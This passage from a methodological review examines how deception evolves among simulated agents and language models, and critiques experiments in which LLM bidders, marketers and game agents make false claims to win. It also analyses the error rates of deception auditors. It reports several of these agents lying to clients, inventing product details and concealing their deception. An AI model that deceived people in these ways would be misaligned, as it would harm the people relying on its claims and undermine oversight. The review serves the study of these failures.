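Song and colleagues ran their simulations with 900 agents on three networks. On the square grid, each agent had four neighbours. On the "scale-free" network, agents averaged about four links, but a few hubs had many more. On the fully connected network, everybody interacted with everybody else. The table shows where permanent agents had their strongest effects on the rest of the population:

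| Network | Permanent truth-tellers | Deceivers among the rest | Permanent investigators | Truth-tellers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 13% | 85% | 29% | 66% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 89% | 1% | 74% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70% | 20% | 80% |

On the scale-free network, nine investigators had about as much effect as hundreds did on the grid. Hubs may be the reason. An agent's payoffs add up across all its links, so a successful hub has a very high total and many neighbours that may copy it. But Song and colleagues placed the permanent investigators at random, and with only nine, the result may depend heavily on whether one lands on a hub. A natural next test would be to place investigators on hubs deliberately.

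Networks can also help deceivers survive. In a well-mixed version of Szolnoki and Perc's milder dilemma, deceivers lose to cooperators once disguise costs more than 0.3. On the grid, they survive at costs up to about 0.4 because cooperators form clusters and deceivers can live alongside them. Local interaction, which often protects cooperators from defectors, can therefore also give deceivers cooperators to exploit.

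In other designs, the network hardly matters. *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (Hartvigsen, 2026) simulated 1,600 agents on a grid. Each agent copies the last move its opponent reports having made, and inherits a probability of reporting its own moves truthfully, which can mutate. Of the five factors tested, the least important was whether opponents were neighbours or came from anywhere on the grid.

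The starting level of honesty mattered much more. When half the agents were cooperators and half were defectors, populations that began by telling the truth at least 75 per cent of the time became truthful cooperators, while those that began below about 70 per cent became lying defectors. This is another tipping point, but it may be partly an artefact of the design. Agents always act on what they hear, however often others have lied, so lying never stops working. Lying defectors ended up with an average score of 20, compared with 24 for truthful cooperators and 8 for defectors that ignored reports.

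It's also unclear how secure the honest outcome is. Hartvigsen says that truthful cooperators resisted invasion, but concludes that a single lying defector could invade any community. Letting agents inherit a tendency to ignore reports would show whether the tipping point still exists when receivers can become sceptical.

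## Letting language models compete for a judge's choice

In some experiments, language models compete to persuade a judge that can't check their claims. The judge therefore rewards a convincing falsehood as much as a convincing truth. Unlike the robots that followed blue light, a judge with fixed instructions can't become more sceptical when signals are no longer reliable, and it isn't penalised for choosing badly.

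### Bidding for a contract

Ying and colleagues built their Bidding Arena around such a judge. In each of its 50 scenarios, two bidders compete for a client's contract. Each bidder knows the client's requirements and its own private profile, which lists its real skills, costs and delivery times. In one scenario, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000, and neither bidder can truthfully promise to meet both limits. The junior developer would charge at least $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the senior one needs ten days but would charge at least $6,500.

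GPT-4o plays the client and sees only the bidders' statements. It is instructed to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, which one offers better value, and which one sounds reliable. A second copy of GPT-4o acts as an auditor, comparing each statement with the bidder's private profile and counting the false claims. In a check on 50 sessions, the client chose the same winner as human experts 96 per cent of the time, and the auditor also agreed closely with the experts.

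Two evenly matched bidders will each win half the contracts, whether both are honest or both lie equally convincingly. Bidders therefore gain nothing as a group by lying. But a liar can gain an advantage over an honest rival by promising everything the client wants. This harms the client, whose losses don't affect anyone's score.

The bidders ran on six models from 2025. Some had explicit permission to misrepresent themselves, while others were asked only to highlight their strengths and persuade the client. After a session, one of the two bidders read the record, including its rival's statements, wrote down what it had learned, and then rewrote its own instructions once. In the neutral version of this step, the bidder was asked why it had won or lost and what it could do better, with no mention of honesty or deception.

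These are the results for bidders whose instructions didn't mention deception:

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Sessions with a falsehood, before and after | False claims per session, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 |
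| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 |

Among bidders with permission to deceive, Qwen improved the most, from 12 to 56 per cent of contracts.

### Whether lying won the contracts

Before any revision, the agents lied in more than 80 per cent of sessions and nearly always lost. Revision raised the share of contracts they won at least fourfold, but increased the number of false claims by only 3 to 16 per cent. Ying and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agents learned to win by refining their lies.

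Models that added more false claims didn't consistently improve more. DeepSeek added 0.40 false claims per session and its win rate rose by 16 points, whereas Qwen added 0.12 and gained 36 points. When Qwen had permission to deceive, its false claims fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82 per session, while its win rate more than quadrupled. The agents may have learned to tell better lies or to write better proposals, and counting false claims can't distinguish between the two.

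The paper's best evidence of a drift towards deception is that the share of an agent's turns containing a falsehood rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. But the "before" figures come from sessions in which each bidder spoke only once, so the share of turns containing a falsehood should equal the share of sessions containing one. The reported shares differ. For example, GPT-5's are 64 per cent of turns and 94 per cent of sessions.

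The starting win rates are also puzzling. The client is instructed to name a winner, yet in single-round sessions the two bidders' win rates never add up to more than 16 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other contracts. In sessions with several rounds, the win rates always add up to 100 per cent. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the client picking a winner more often.

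The sessions with several rounds offer some evidence that lying helps. Ying and colleagues tested seven pairs of models, each with and without permission to deceive, for a total of 14 match-ups. The bidder that won more contracts made more false claims in 11 match-ups and fewer in two, and the other was a tie. But the difference was never more than half a false claim per session. The second bidder won ten of the 14 match-ups, which suggests that the profiles or the order of speaking mattered too.

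### Steering agents towards honesty or deceit

Ying and colleagues also tried to steer the revisions of three models, using ten scenarios in which bidders had permission to deceive. They told deception-guided agents that the truth was a disadvantage and that they should win at all costs. They told honesty-guided agents not to lie because discovery would ruin their reputation. In the arena, though, the client never discovers a lie and bidders have no reputation to lose.

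Honesty-guided agents could also win, and Gemini won every contract, but the bids weren't honest. The auditor found falsehoods in about 40 per cent of the agents' turns. It also counted 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session for Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 after neutral revision. Ying and colleagues describe this as greater "rhetorical intensity", but they define the measure as a count of false claims. The agents' own assessments support the auditor, because they admitted to deception every time the auditor found it. The experiment therefore compares ways of encouraging dishonest bidders to win, and doesn't show how a truthful bidder would do.

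Deception-guided agents admitted less of their deception. Gemini acknowledged 67 per cent of the deception the auditor found, and Qwen 70 per cent. Some agents described it as bluffing or said their instructions required it. Ying and colleagues interpret the missing admissions as self-deception. A simpler explanation is that an agent told to win at all costs is also less candid about how it won.

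Ying and colleagues tested whether strategies that agents had developed in one scenario worked in nine others. Unrevised agents won 11 to 22 per cent of the contracts in the new scenarios. Deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won all of them, while honesty-guided Qwen won 67 per cent. They conclude that deception is a general skill, whereas honesty has to suit the situation.

Nine scenarios are too few to support that conclusion firmly. If each scenario counts once, Qwen won all nine with deceptive guidance and six with the other kind. If both kinds worked equally well, a gap this large in favour of deception would still appear about 10 per cent of the time. The researchers repeated the runs, which reduces the randomness within each scenario but doesn't add more scenarios.

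The experiment gives even less support to the claim that deception is evolutionarily stable, because it didn't include selection or test whether honest bidders could spread. Only one bidder in each session revised its instructions, so the results also don't show what happens when both competitors adapt. These six models did make many false claims when bidding, and revising their instructions without guidance on honesty didn't make them more truthful.

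### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested something closer to selection. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who read both and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

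This process selects among messages, so a false claim can spread even if the model has no representation of why it works. The original pitch for one watch case didn't mention the case's material. After training on choices alone, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After training on comments as well, it described the case as soft silicone, which wasn't in the product description. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell that the detail was invented.

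The table shows the results of training on both choices and comments. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to find false claims. The message counts are approximate because they come from the paper's percentages:

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 9 → 13 |
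| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 23 → 27 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 58 → 74 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 52 → 66 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 17 → 49 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 80 → 57 |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But the relative increases that El and Zou emphasise can make small changes look large. Llama's 14 per cent rise in misleading sales pitches amounts to three or four pitches in 1,024. Only the social-media changes are hard to attribute to chance, and they went in opposite directions. The abstract also pairs the 14 per cent figure with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales that came from the other training method.

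The effect of competition on honesty also depended partly on what the simulated audience liked. In the main experiment, El and Zou described audience members through short biographies. When they used only details such as age, education and income, training still made the models more persuasive. Misleading sales pitches increased by an average of 18 per cent, but false claims in election messages didn't increase on average.

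The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. Human raters preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This supports the use of simulated customers, but the test covered only one model and one task, and it did not measure whether false claims were the reason for the preference.

### False announcements in a sustainability game

Language models can also mislead one another when no judge chooses between them. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 agents that all ran on GPT-5 mini. The agents built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours on a network and drew on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out, everybody lost. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore it.

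In some runs, agents could announce whether they planned to attack on the next turn, and whom. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did. They found that 44 per cent of the announcements were false when the prompt didn't mention lying, rising to 65 per cent when it permitted lying.

The first figure, 44 per cent, may overstate how often agents lied, because it also counts agents that sincerely changed their minds. An agent could have good reason to call off an attack or choose another target if its neighbours' armies grew or shrank before the next turn. Permission to lie probably didn't make such changes of plan much more common, so the increase to 65 per cent is better evidence of deliberate deception.

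In most false announcements, the agent either made a threat that it didn't carry out or attacked a different target from the one it had named. Allowing agents to lie doubled the share of announcements followed by an attack on a different target, from 17 to 34 per cent. Only about 0.4 to 2 per cent of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack. Agents may have been reluctant to betray a neighbour, but the figure would also be low if they seldom promised peace.

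Bhandary and colleagues also gave some agents a record of how truthful their neighbours had been. The record made broken promises of peace rarer and helped preserve the biosphere, but it hardly changed the overall rate of false announcements. More surprisingly, permission to lie also helped preserve the biosphere. It raised the share of agents that survived from 26 to 40 per cent without the record and from 32 to 47 per cent with it. Attacks increased slightly at the same time, so the agents hadn't become more peaceful.

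These results show that false statements don't always harm the group, but they don't show that lying spreads, because agents kept the same prompts throughout and none reproduced. The researchers also didn't report whether agents that lied more survived more often than others in the same run.

### Competing with visible code

The bidders and the agents in the sustainability game could hide their plans, but *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studied agents that could hide much less. The language model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play games for it, and each program could read its opponent's code before making a move. After every ten-move match, the model saw the opponent's code and the result, then wrote a new program.

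Three prompts gave the agents different aims. Payoff-maximising agents tried only to earn as much as possible. Cooperative agents also tried to earn a high score, but without deceiving or harming their opponents. Deceptive agents could mislead opponents whenever that helped, including through how they wrote their code.

The agents played two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid, and each has its own colour of coin. Picking up any coin earns a player one point, but picking up a coin of the opponent's colour also makes the opponent lose two points, so players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

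Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured what each type of agent earned against each of the others, and put the averages into the replicator equation to calculate which types would spread:

- In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over from every starting mixture, and both cooperative and deceptive agents disappeared.
- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative agents and deceptive agents were each stable once common, so the winner depended on the starting mixture.

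In the second result, "deceptive" refers to the agents' prompt, and their programs may have behaved much like the others, so the result doesn't establish that deception can be evolutionarily stable even when code is visible. In the prisoner's dilemma, programs became simpler over successive matches and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. A population of deceptive agents could therefore consist largely of programs that reciprocate. The agents wrote new programs between matches, but none of the programs reproduced or mutated, so the replicator equation only predicts what selection would do.

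Little of an agent's planned deception may reach its final program. In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program predicted the opponent's move but included neither the decoy nor the comments, perhaps because the prompt for writing the code forbade comments. If the program did well, it probably did so by predicting its opponent accurately rather than because the opponent misunderstood it.

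Visible code could still make deception harder, because language models are fairly good at reading it. In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84 per cent of the time, even after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. But during the games, programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and relied more on past behaviour after that.

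The study doesn't include games with hidden code, so it can't show whether making code visible reduced deception. The source of the reward may matter just as much. A bidder wins by making a promise that the client believes, whereas a program earns points only from its own and its opponent's moves. Misleading the opponent helps only if it makes the opponent play worse.

### Checking claims and paying on results

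Three features of the Bidding Arena seem likely to encourage deception:

- Bidders have private information.
- Each contract is a one-off.
- Nobody checks whether the winner can do the work.

Ying and colleagues varied permission to deceive and the guidance for revision. They kept all three the same in every condition, so their experiment can't show how much each contributes.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a customer-service benchmark in which an agent works for a company that owes a customer something, such as a refund, but would prefer not to provide it. Before each conversation, a neutral question tests whether the agent knows what the customer is entitled to. The benchmark counts lies only when the agent answered that question correctly, so it separates lying from ignorance better than the Bidding Arena does.

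The incentive had a large effect. Without it, none of the 16 models with reported results made false claims in more than 2.1 per cent of cases, but with it, the average across all 18 models was about 24 per cent. The models differed widely, though. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases. The high rates of lying in the Bidding Arena may therefore be a poor guide to newer models or other tasks.

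The researchers also varied how readily the simulated customer checked the agent's claims. This hardly affected how often agents lied, but it did affect how often the lies worked. Among the 11 models that lied most often, 18 per cent of lies succeeded against suspicious customers, compared with 58 per cent against trusting ones. Selection could turn this difference into a change in behaviour, because agents would gain less from lying to suspicious customers, but the benchmark's main test doesn't include selection.

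When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to favour the company's preferred outcome, its lying didn't clearly increase. The model already lied in about half of cases, so it may have had less to learn from this training than El and Zou's models, which rarely made false claims at first. Training it to favour what the customer was entitled to did reduce lying.

How much checking a contract might need depends partly on the penalty for a false bid. Suppose a false bid wins half the time and an honest one wins a tenth of the time, and ignore the cost of doing the work. If the client discovers a false bid with probability *p* and refuses to pay, a dishonest bidder earns an average of 0.5(1 − *p*) times the contract price. An honest bidder earns an average of 0.1 times the price, which is more only if *p* is above 0.8. If a bidder caught lying also has to pay compensation equal to the contract price,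 the dishonest bidder's average falls to (0.5 − *p*) times the price, and the honest bidder earns more once *p* is above 0.4.

Repeated contracts could add to this penalty, because a client that remembered a broken promise could hire someone else next time. The sustainability game shows that a record of past honesty doesn't necessarily reduce false statements by itself, but its agents weren't under selection and didn't revise their strategies. In the Bidding Arena, researchers could let the auditor report to the client after each contract and vary whether the same client returned. They could also show the client some or all of each bidder's profile before it chose. Running these versions with the same models and number of revisions would show which of the three features matters most.

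## Testing whether the environment caused the result

Suppose a researcher adds selection to the Bidding Arena, runs it with and without checks on the winner's work, and finds fewer false claims with the checks. The checks may have caused the difference, but the language model that rewrites the prompts may also tend to write honest-sounding ones, or one ancestor's descendants may have taken over one of the populations by chance. A run without selection is the best first step in ruling out these other explanations.

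### A market with the selection taken out

Pilgrim and colleagues built that control into their market experiment, which makes it a good model. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer the same arithmetic problem each round, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Only their system prompts differ. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and receives 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance falls below zero, the program removes it and picks a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors. Sonnet 4.6 then writes a variation on the parent's prompt for the replacement agent.

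In one market, an agent pays 500 units for each wrong answer, so it needs 80 per cent accuracy to break even. In the other, it pays one unit for each token it writes (a token is a word or part of a word), so it breaks even at 100 tokens. In the first round, agents in each market lost a little over 200 units on average, a rate that would bankrupt them in about five rounds. The agents and the rewriting model received no feedback and no information about these rules, so they couldn't plan around the payments.

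In the neutral condition there was no money. The program removed two random agents in each round and chose random parents for their replacements. Copying and mutation therefore continued, but an agent's behaviour had no effect on its chance of having offspring. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds, with the same questions in all three:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
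|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points under the fine, but it also rose by 29 points when nothing selected for it (last row). Comparing the final rounds is fairer, and there accuracy was 27 points higher with the fine than in the neutral environment. The same comparison makes the token charge's effect look larger. Judged only by the change within its own run, the charge seems to have lowered accuracy by 27 points, but its agents ended up 57 points below the neutral ones.

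The likely reason is that Sonnet tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, and elaborate prompts produce better answers and more working. The evidence for this bias is inconclusive, because the neutral rise in accuracy had a *p*-value of 0.117 after correction for the paper's 12 tests. But ten runs are too few to rule out the bias, so it is safer to compare the markets with the neutral condition than with their own starting points. In that comparison, selection explains three of the four changes. The fourth, the rise in token use under the fine, was not clearly larger than the neutral rise.

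The control replaced about 48 agents per run, compared with 19 in the market with fines, so its prompts were rewritten more often. The fine's effect may therefore be larger than 27 points. A closer control would match the number of removals in each round of a market run, and choose the agents to remove and the parents of their replacements at random.

Other rewriting models have biases too. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row, accepting every valid change. They tested 50 wordings of the instruction on three starting programs. In 87 per cent of these chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures, while a conventional operator that replaced random pieces of the program produced about 143. The model averaged 140 structures when told to make "exploratory modifications" but 1.7 when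 told to make "a small mutation".

These results come from one tiny programming language, and Gurkan and colleagues examined the programs' structure, not what they did. Still, the results are a good reason to do a separate neutral run for every mutation prompt. They also suggest that a population can stop changing merely because the rewriting model has stopped producing anything new, which could be mistaken for the population reaching a stable strategy.

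### A trait that nobody priced

The market that charged for tokens had no penalty for wrong answers and no extra charge for right ones. Accuracy collapsed there because it depended on token use. Sonnet mostly gets such sums right by writing out the steps, and the surviving prompts forbade this with instructions such as "Do not write a single word".

Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, meaning they share a cause and so change together under selection. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so selection didn't create the link.

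A researcher who saw only the fall in accuracy might wrongly conclude that selection had favored bad answers. The same mistake is easy to make with deception. If a designer rewards short bids, false claims might increase because short bids leave out the qualifications that would have made the claims true. These false claims wouldn't count as functional deception, because they wouldn't have spread by misleading anyone. One test is to compare bidders with equally long bids and see whether those that make false claims leave more copies. Biologists do something similar when they regress fitness on two traits at once to estimate the effect of each with the other held constant.

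### Counting runs instead of agents

Each condition in the market experiment ended with 200 agents, but they weren't 200 independent results. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, all the final agents descended from a single founder. If that founder happened to have an unusual prompt, treating its 20 descendants as separate results would count the same accident 20 times. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore averaged the agents in each run and compared the ten averages.

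A standard formula shows how much difference this makes. If *N* agents come from runs of *m* agents each, and the correlation between agents in the same run is ρ, they are worth about this many independent agents:

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If 200 agents are split into runs of 20, and the correlation between agents in the same run is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 19 independent agents. At a correlation of 0.9, they provide about as much as 11. An analysis that treats all 200 as independent will find many falsely significant effects.

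The number of runs also limits what a test can detect. Pilgrim and colleagues used a test that ranks the changes across runs and checks whether they mostly go in one direction. If all ten runs move the same way, *p* is 2/1,024, or 0.002. With five runs, the number Vallinder and Hughes had for each model, the lowest *p* this test can give is 2/32, or 0.06, so even a very large change over time could not pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

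Too few runs can also produce misleading results. When Zúñiga Bolívar first ran Gemini 3.1 Pro's strategies, with 100 runs per condition, accidental moves seemed to make cooperative takeovers more common. With 500 runs, accidental moves made takeovers 6 points less common, as one would expect. More runs reduce the uncertainty from randomness in the evolutionary process, but not the uncertainty from using a single set of strategies.

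### Changing one setting, then crossing settings

One market has a fine but no token charge and the other has a token charge but no fine, so they differ in two ways. Pilgrim and colleagues chose them to show that two simple rules produce different behaviour, and the behaviour did differ. To find out how the fine and the charge interact, a researcher would also need a market with both.

It is hard to use the same bankruptcy rule in every market. An agent with the accuracy and token use that evolved under the fine would lose 373 units per round if it also had to pay for tokens, so nearly all agents would go bankrupt. Raising the pay to 500 would fix this, but it would remove the selection pressure in the market that only charges for tokens, where agents initially used about 310. A better solution is to remove the two least profitable agents each round, because survival then depends only on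 rank and the same rule works in every market.

Testing settings in combination matters because the effect of one can depend on another. In the grid world of Reggia and colleagues, placing offspring near their parents made little difference to signalling when there were 100 agents or more, because nearly all of them evolved to signal anyway. With only 25 agents, random placement left signalling at about the level that mutation alone would produce. Placing offspring near their parents raised the share that signalled about predators to about 75 per cent, because it kept signallers close enough to hear one another.

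### Cutting the channel and stopping mutation

If a setting seems to change behaviour through signals, the next check is to disable the signals. Floreano and colleagues did this by switching off the robots' lights. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller let the robots flash but made them blind to blue light. The correlation between relatedness and foraging performance was 0.64 among robots that could see the light, but 0.12 among blind robots, which could easily have been chance. Relatedness therefore improved foraging through the signals rather than by making the robots drive better.

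Blinding the receivers also shows what information the light would give if no robot responded to it. Among unrelated robots, those that could see gave less reliable information about food than blind ones, so selection must have removed information that the robots would otherwise have given away. With language models, deleting messages also shortens the prompt, so a researcher could instead deliver messages from a different run, which look normal but have no connection to the sender's situation.

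Switching off mutation tests whether a behaviour persists because selection favours it or only because mutation keeps reintroducing it. Suppose cooperators leave 10 per cent fewer copies than defectors, and 1 per cent of the defectors' offspring mutate into cooperators. Cooperators will settle at about 0.01/0.1, or 10 per cent of the population, even though selection always works against them. Without mutation they would die out. Jha and colleagues used this check for the opposite purpose, to show that stealing stayed rare even when mutation couldn't break the behaviour.

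*Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that once everyone in a population without mutation follows the same strategy, strategies can no longer change, so the result depends on the starting mix of strategies. Researchers should therefore repeat the mutation-free runs from several starting mixes.

### Introducing a rare type

A behaviour that takes over from a random start isn't necessarily stable. To test stability, a researcher can let a population settle, switch off mutation, add a few agents of another type and see whether they spread. The test should go in both directions:

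| Can rare deceivers spread among honest agents? | Can rare honest agents spread among deceivers? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Deception takes over |
| No | Yes | Honesty takes over |
| Yes | Yes | Both persist |
| No | No | Whichever is common at the start wins |

In a finite population, a newcomer must take over more often than it would by chance, which is 5 per cent of the time for one agent among 20. Distinguishing a true rate of 10 per cent from 5 per cent takes nearly 200 introductions. With language models, counting the copies that newcomers leave in their first generation may take less computation, although this can miss types that do well only once they are more common.

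### Longer runs, other settings and other starting points

Even a population that passes the invasion test may not stay stable. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt Axelrod's 1986 model of metanorms, which are norms that agents should punish those who don't punish. Each of the model's 20 agents inherits two traits: boldness, which governs how readily it defects, and vengefulness, which governs how often it punishes defectors and agents who don't punish them. Defecting earns an agent 3 points and takes 1 from every other agent. Each punishment takes 9 points from the offender and 2 from the punisher.

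Axelrod ran the model five times for 100 generations, and the norm against defection held every time. Five successes in five runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. Galan and Izquierdo did 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. The norm was in place in almost every run after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed later.

The cause was drift, which threatens punishers whenever defectors are rare. Forgiving agents became common by chance, and the next defectors met too few punishers. At full strength the norm resists any single mutant, so it would have passed an invasion test at generation 100. Introducing defectors again at later points would be more likely to reveal the weakness.

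Galan and Izquierdo also changed other features of the model:

| Change | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutation ten times rarer | Collapsed sooner and recovered less often |
| Penalty for not punishing, and the cost of imposing it, ten times smaller | Collapsed quickly |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | Collapsed quickly and almost always |
| Reward for defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Held in almost every run |

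The last result seems counterintuitive, but the same explanation fits it. A bigger temptation keeps some agents defecting, which gives the others regular opportunities to catch and punish those who don't punish defectors. Vengefulness therefore remains an advantage. A sweep like this also prevents a researcher from presenting a result as general when it depends on one arbitrary number. In the original model, a forgiving agent could in principle lose 3,078 points to punishments in a single round, a thousand times what it could gain by defecting.

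A sweep can also show where a change happens. In Reggia and colleagues' grid world, choosing the best-fed candidates as parents suppressed alarm calls, and most of the fall came when the number of candidates rose from two to three. With two candidates, food reserves made no difference and 95 per cent of agents signalled, but with three only 22 per cent did.

Varying the starting population helps show whether a run was long enough. If populations that start honest and populations that start deceptive end up alike, the starting point probably doesn't matter. If they remain different, there may be a tipping point between them, or the experiment may have been too short, and only longer runs can distinguish these possibilities.

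### Rewording the game

When the agents are language models, the wording is another setting to vary. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suggests that the game may be overrepresented in their training data. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), models judged whether a donor had behaved well. Nearly all of them gave verdicts that varied with the gender and cultural background implied by the characters' names, and even more with the story around the donation. Claude 3.5 Haiku was fairly consistent, while Grok 2 was less so.

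If a researcher tests a fine with only one story, the result may apply only to that story. To check, the researcher can write several versions with the same payoffs, swap the names at random, and run every environment with every version. The amount of cooperation will probably vary between stories, so the researcher should look at whether the fine changes it in the same direction each time.

### Measuring deception

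Researchers can measure deception by how much information a signal carries, by how much receivers lose, or by asking an auditor who knows the truth. Each method can fail differently, so it is best to use at least two.

Mitri and colleagues' information index depends on how often food lies in each quarter of a robot's view. If *w*₁ to *w*₄ are these proportions, from the brightest blue quarter to the darkest, the uncertainty about the food's direction is:

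*H* = −(*w*₁ ln *w*₁ + *w*₂ ln *w*₂ + *w*₃ ln *w*₃ + *w*₄ ln *w*₄)

*H* is highest, at 1.39, when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. The index is the fraction of that uncertainty that the light removes, (1.39 − *H*)/1.39. If the food is in the brightest quarter 70 per cent of the time and in each of the others 10 per cent, *H* is 0.94 and the index is 0.32.

The index works much better than counting signals. In Mitri and colleagues' relatedness experiment, it had a correlation of 0.84 with foraging performance. Flashing frequency was a poor guide because frequent flashing went with bad performance among unrelated robots and good performance among clones. But the index doesn't measure honesty. If food were always in the darkest quarter, the index would be 1, and a robot that drove towards the light would always go the wrong way. A low value could come from either concealment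 or random flashing. Researchers therefore also need to know how receivers respond.

The simplest way to test whether signals harm receivers is to compare their scores with those of agents that can't perceive the signals. But an average can hide a lot of deception, because a few valuable true signals can outweigh many false ones. To find which receivers false signals harmed, a researcher has to replay individual encounters without the false signal and see what the receiver would have done. Even then, a loss may have a cause other than deception, such as crowding when an honest signal draws many agents to the same food.

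With language models, researchers can measure a listener's beliefs instead of its payoff. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) calculates how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation. Across 60 dialogues, this measure matched human ratings of deception better than counting falsehoods did. It can detect a speaker who misleads by saying only true things, but it will also count an honest statement as deceptive if the listener misunderstands it.

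An auditor with access to the facts, such as the GPT-4o model in the Bidding Arena, can miss true but misleading statements and omissions, and it also makes mistakes. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that one such auditor flagged 88.9 per cent of the responses that people labelled deceptive and 11.4 per cent of those they labelled honest.

Those error rates sound acceptable, but they distort results badly when deception is rare. If 5 per cent of statements are deceptive, the monitor will flag about 15 per cent, and most of those will be honest. If deception doubles to 10 per cent, the monitor will flag about 19 per cent, so a doubling will look like a rise of a quarter. When the error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them:

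true share = (flagged share − 0.114) / (0.889 − 0.114)

Estimating the error rates requires many human labels, and some studies have very few. For *LH-Deception* (2025), one expert spent three hours checking an auditor's 16 judgements from a single run and disagreed with one. That result is compatible with a true error rate from below 1 per cent to about 30 per cent. Human annotators also don't always agree with each other. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), agreement between two human annotators was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 between humans and a language model.

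Using several language-model judges helps only up to a point, because they may make the same mistakes. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* had other models re-grade its conversations. The main comparisons came out in the same direction, but some judges gave very different levels of deception. Some also produced output that the software couldn't read, a separate source of error. Comparisons made with the same judge are therefore more trustworthy than the deception percentages.

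The agents that survive selection may also be those whose lies the auditor misses, so an auditor that was accurate in the first generation could be much less accurate by the last. People should label random samples from both generations without knowing which generation or condition each sample came from.

### A worked design

Suppose a researcher expects that fining robots for false signals will make signals useful among unrelated robots but will help less among relatives, which already have a reason to be honest. The relatedness experiment is a good template. It uses groups of eight robots, food that only six can reach at once, and 500 generations of individual selection. A group with eight different genomes has a relatedness of 0, and a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot has a relatedness of 0.75. The robots can't punish one another, so the program fines a robot points whenever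 it flashes while away from the food.

The outcome to measure is how much the lights help, which is the foraging score of sighted robots, before fines, minus the score of blind robots under the same rules. These are the numbers of runs:

| Rule | Unrelated robots | Close relatives |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 64 sighted, 64 blind | 64 sighted, 64 blind |
| Fine for flashing away from food | 64 sighted, 64 blind | 64 sighted, 64 blind |
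| Same fine for flashing anywhere | 64 sighted, 64 blind | None |
| No fine, parents chosen at random | 64 sighted | 64 sighted |

Each treatment needs 64 runs because of the hardest comparison, which tests whether fines help relatives less. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two treatments requires about 16 runs of each. The claim about fines involves eight averages instead of two, because measuring each effect of a fine means comparing sighted and blind robots both with and without it. Detecting a difference of the same size then takes four times as many runs per treatment. The total is 768 runs, which is a lot for language models but modest for simulated robots. Reggia and colleagues did about 11,000 runs of their grid world in 2001.

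The hypothesis would be wrong, at least in part, if any of these things happened:

- With the fine, sighted unrelated robots still did no better than blind ones.
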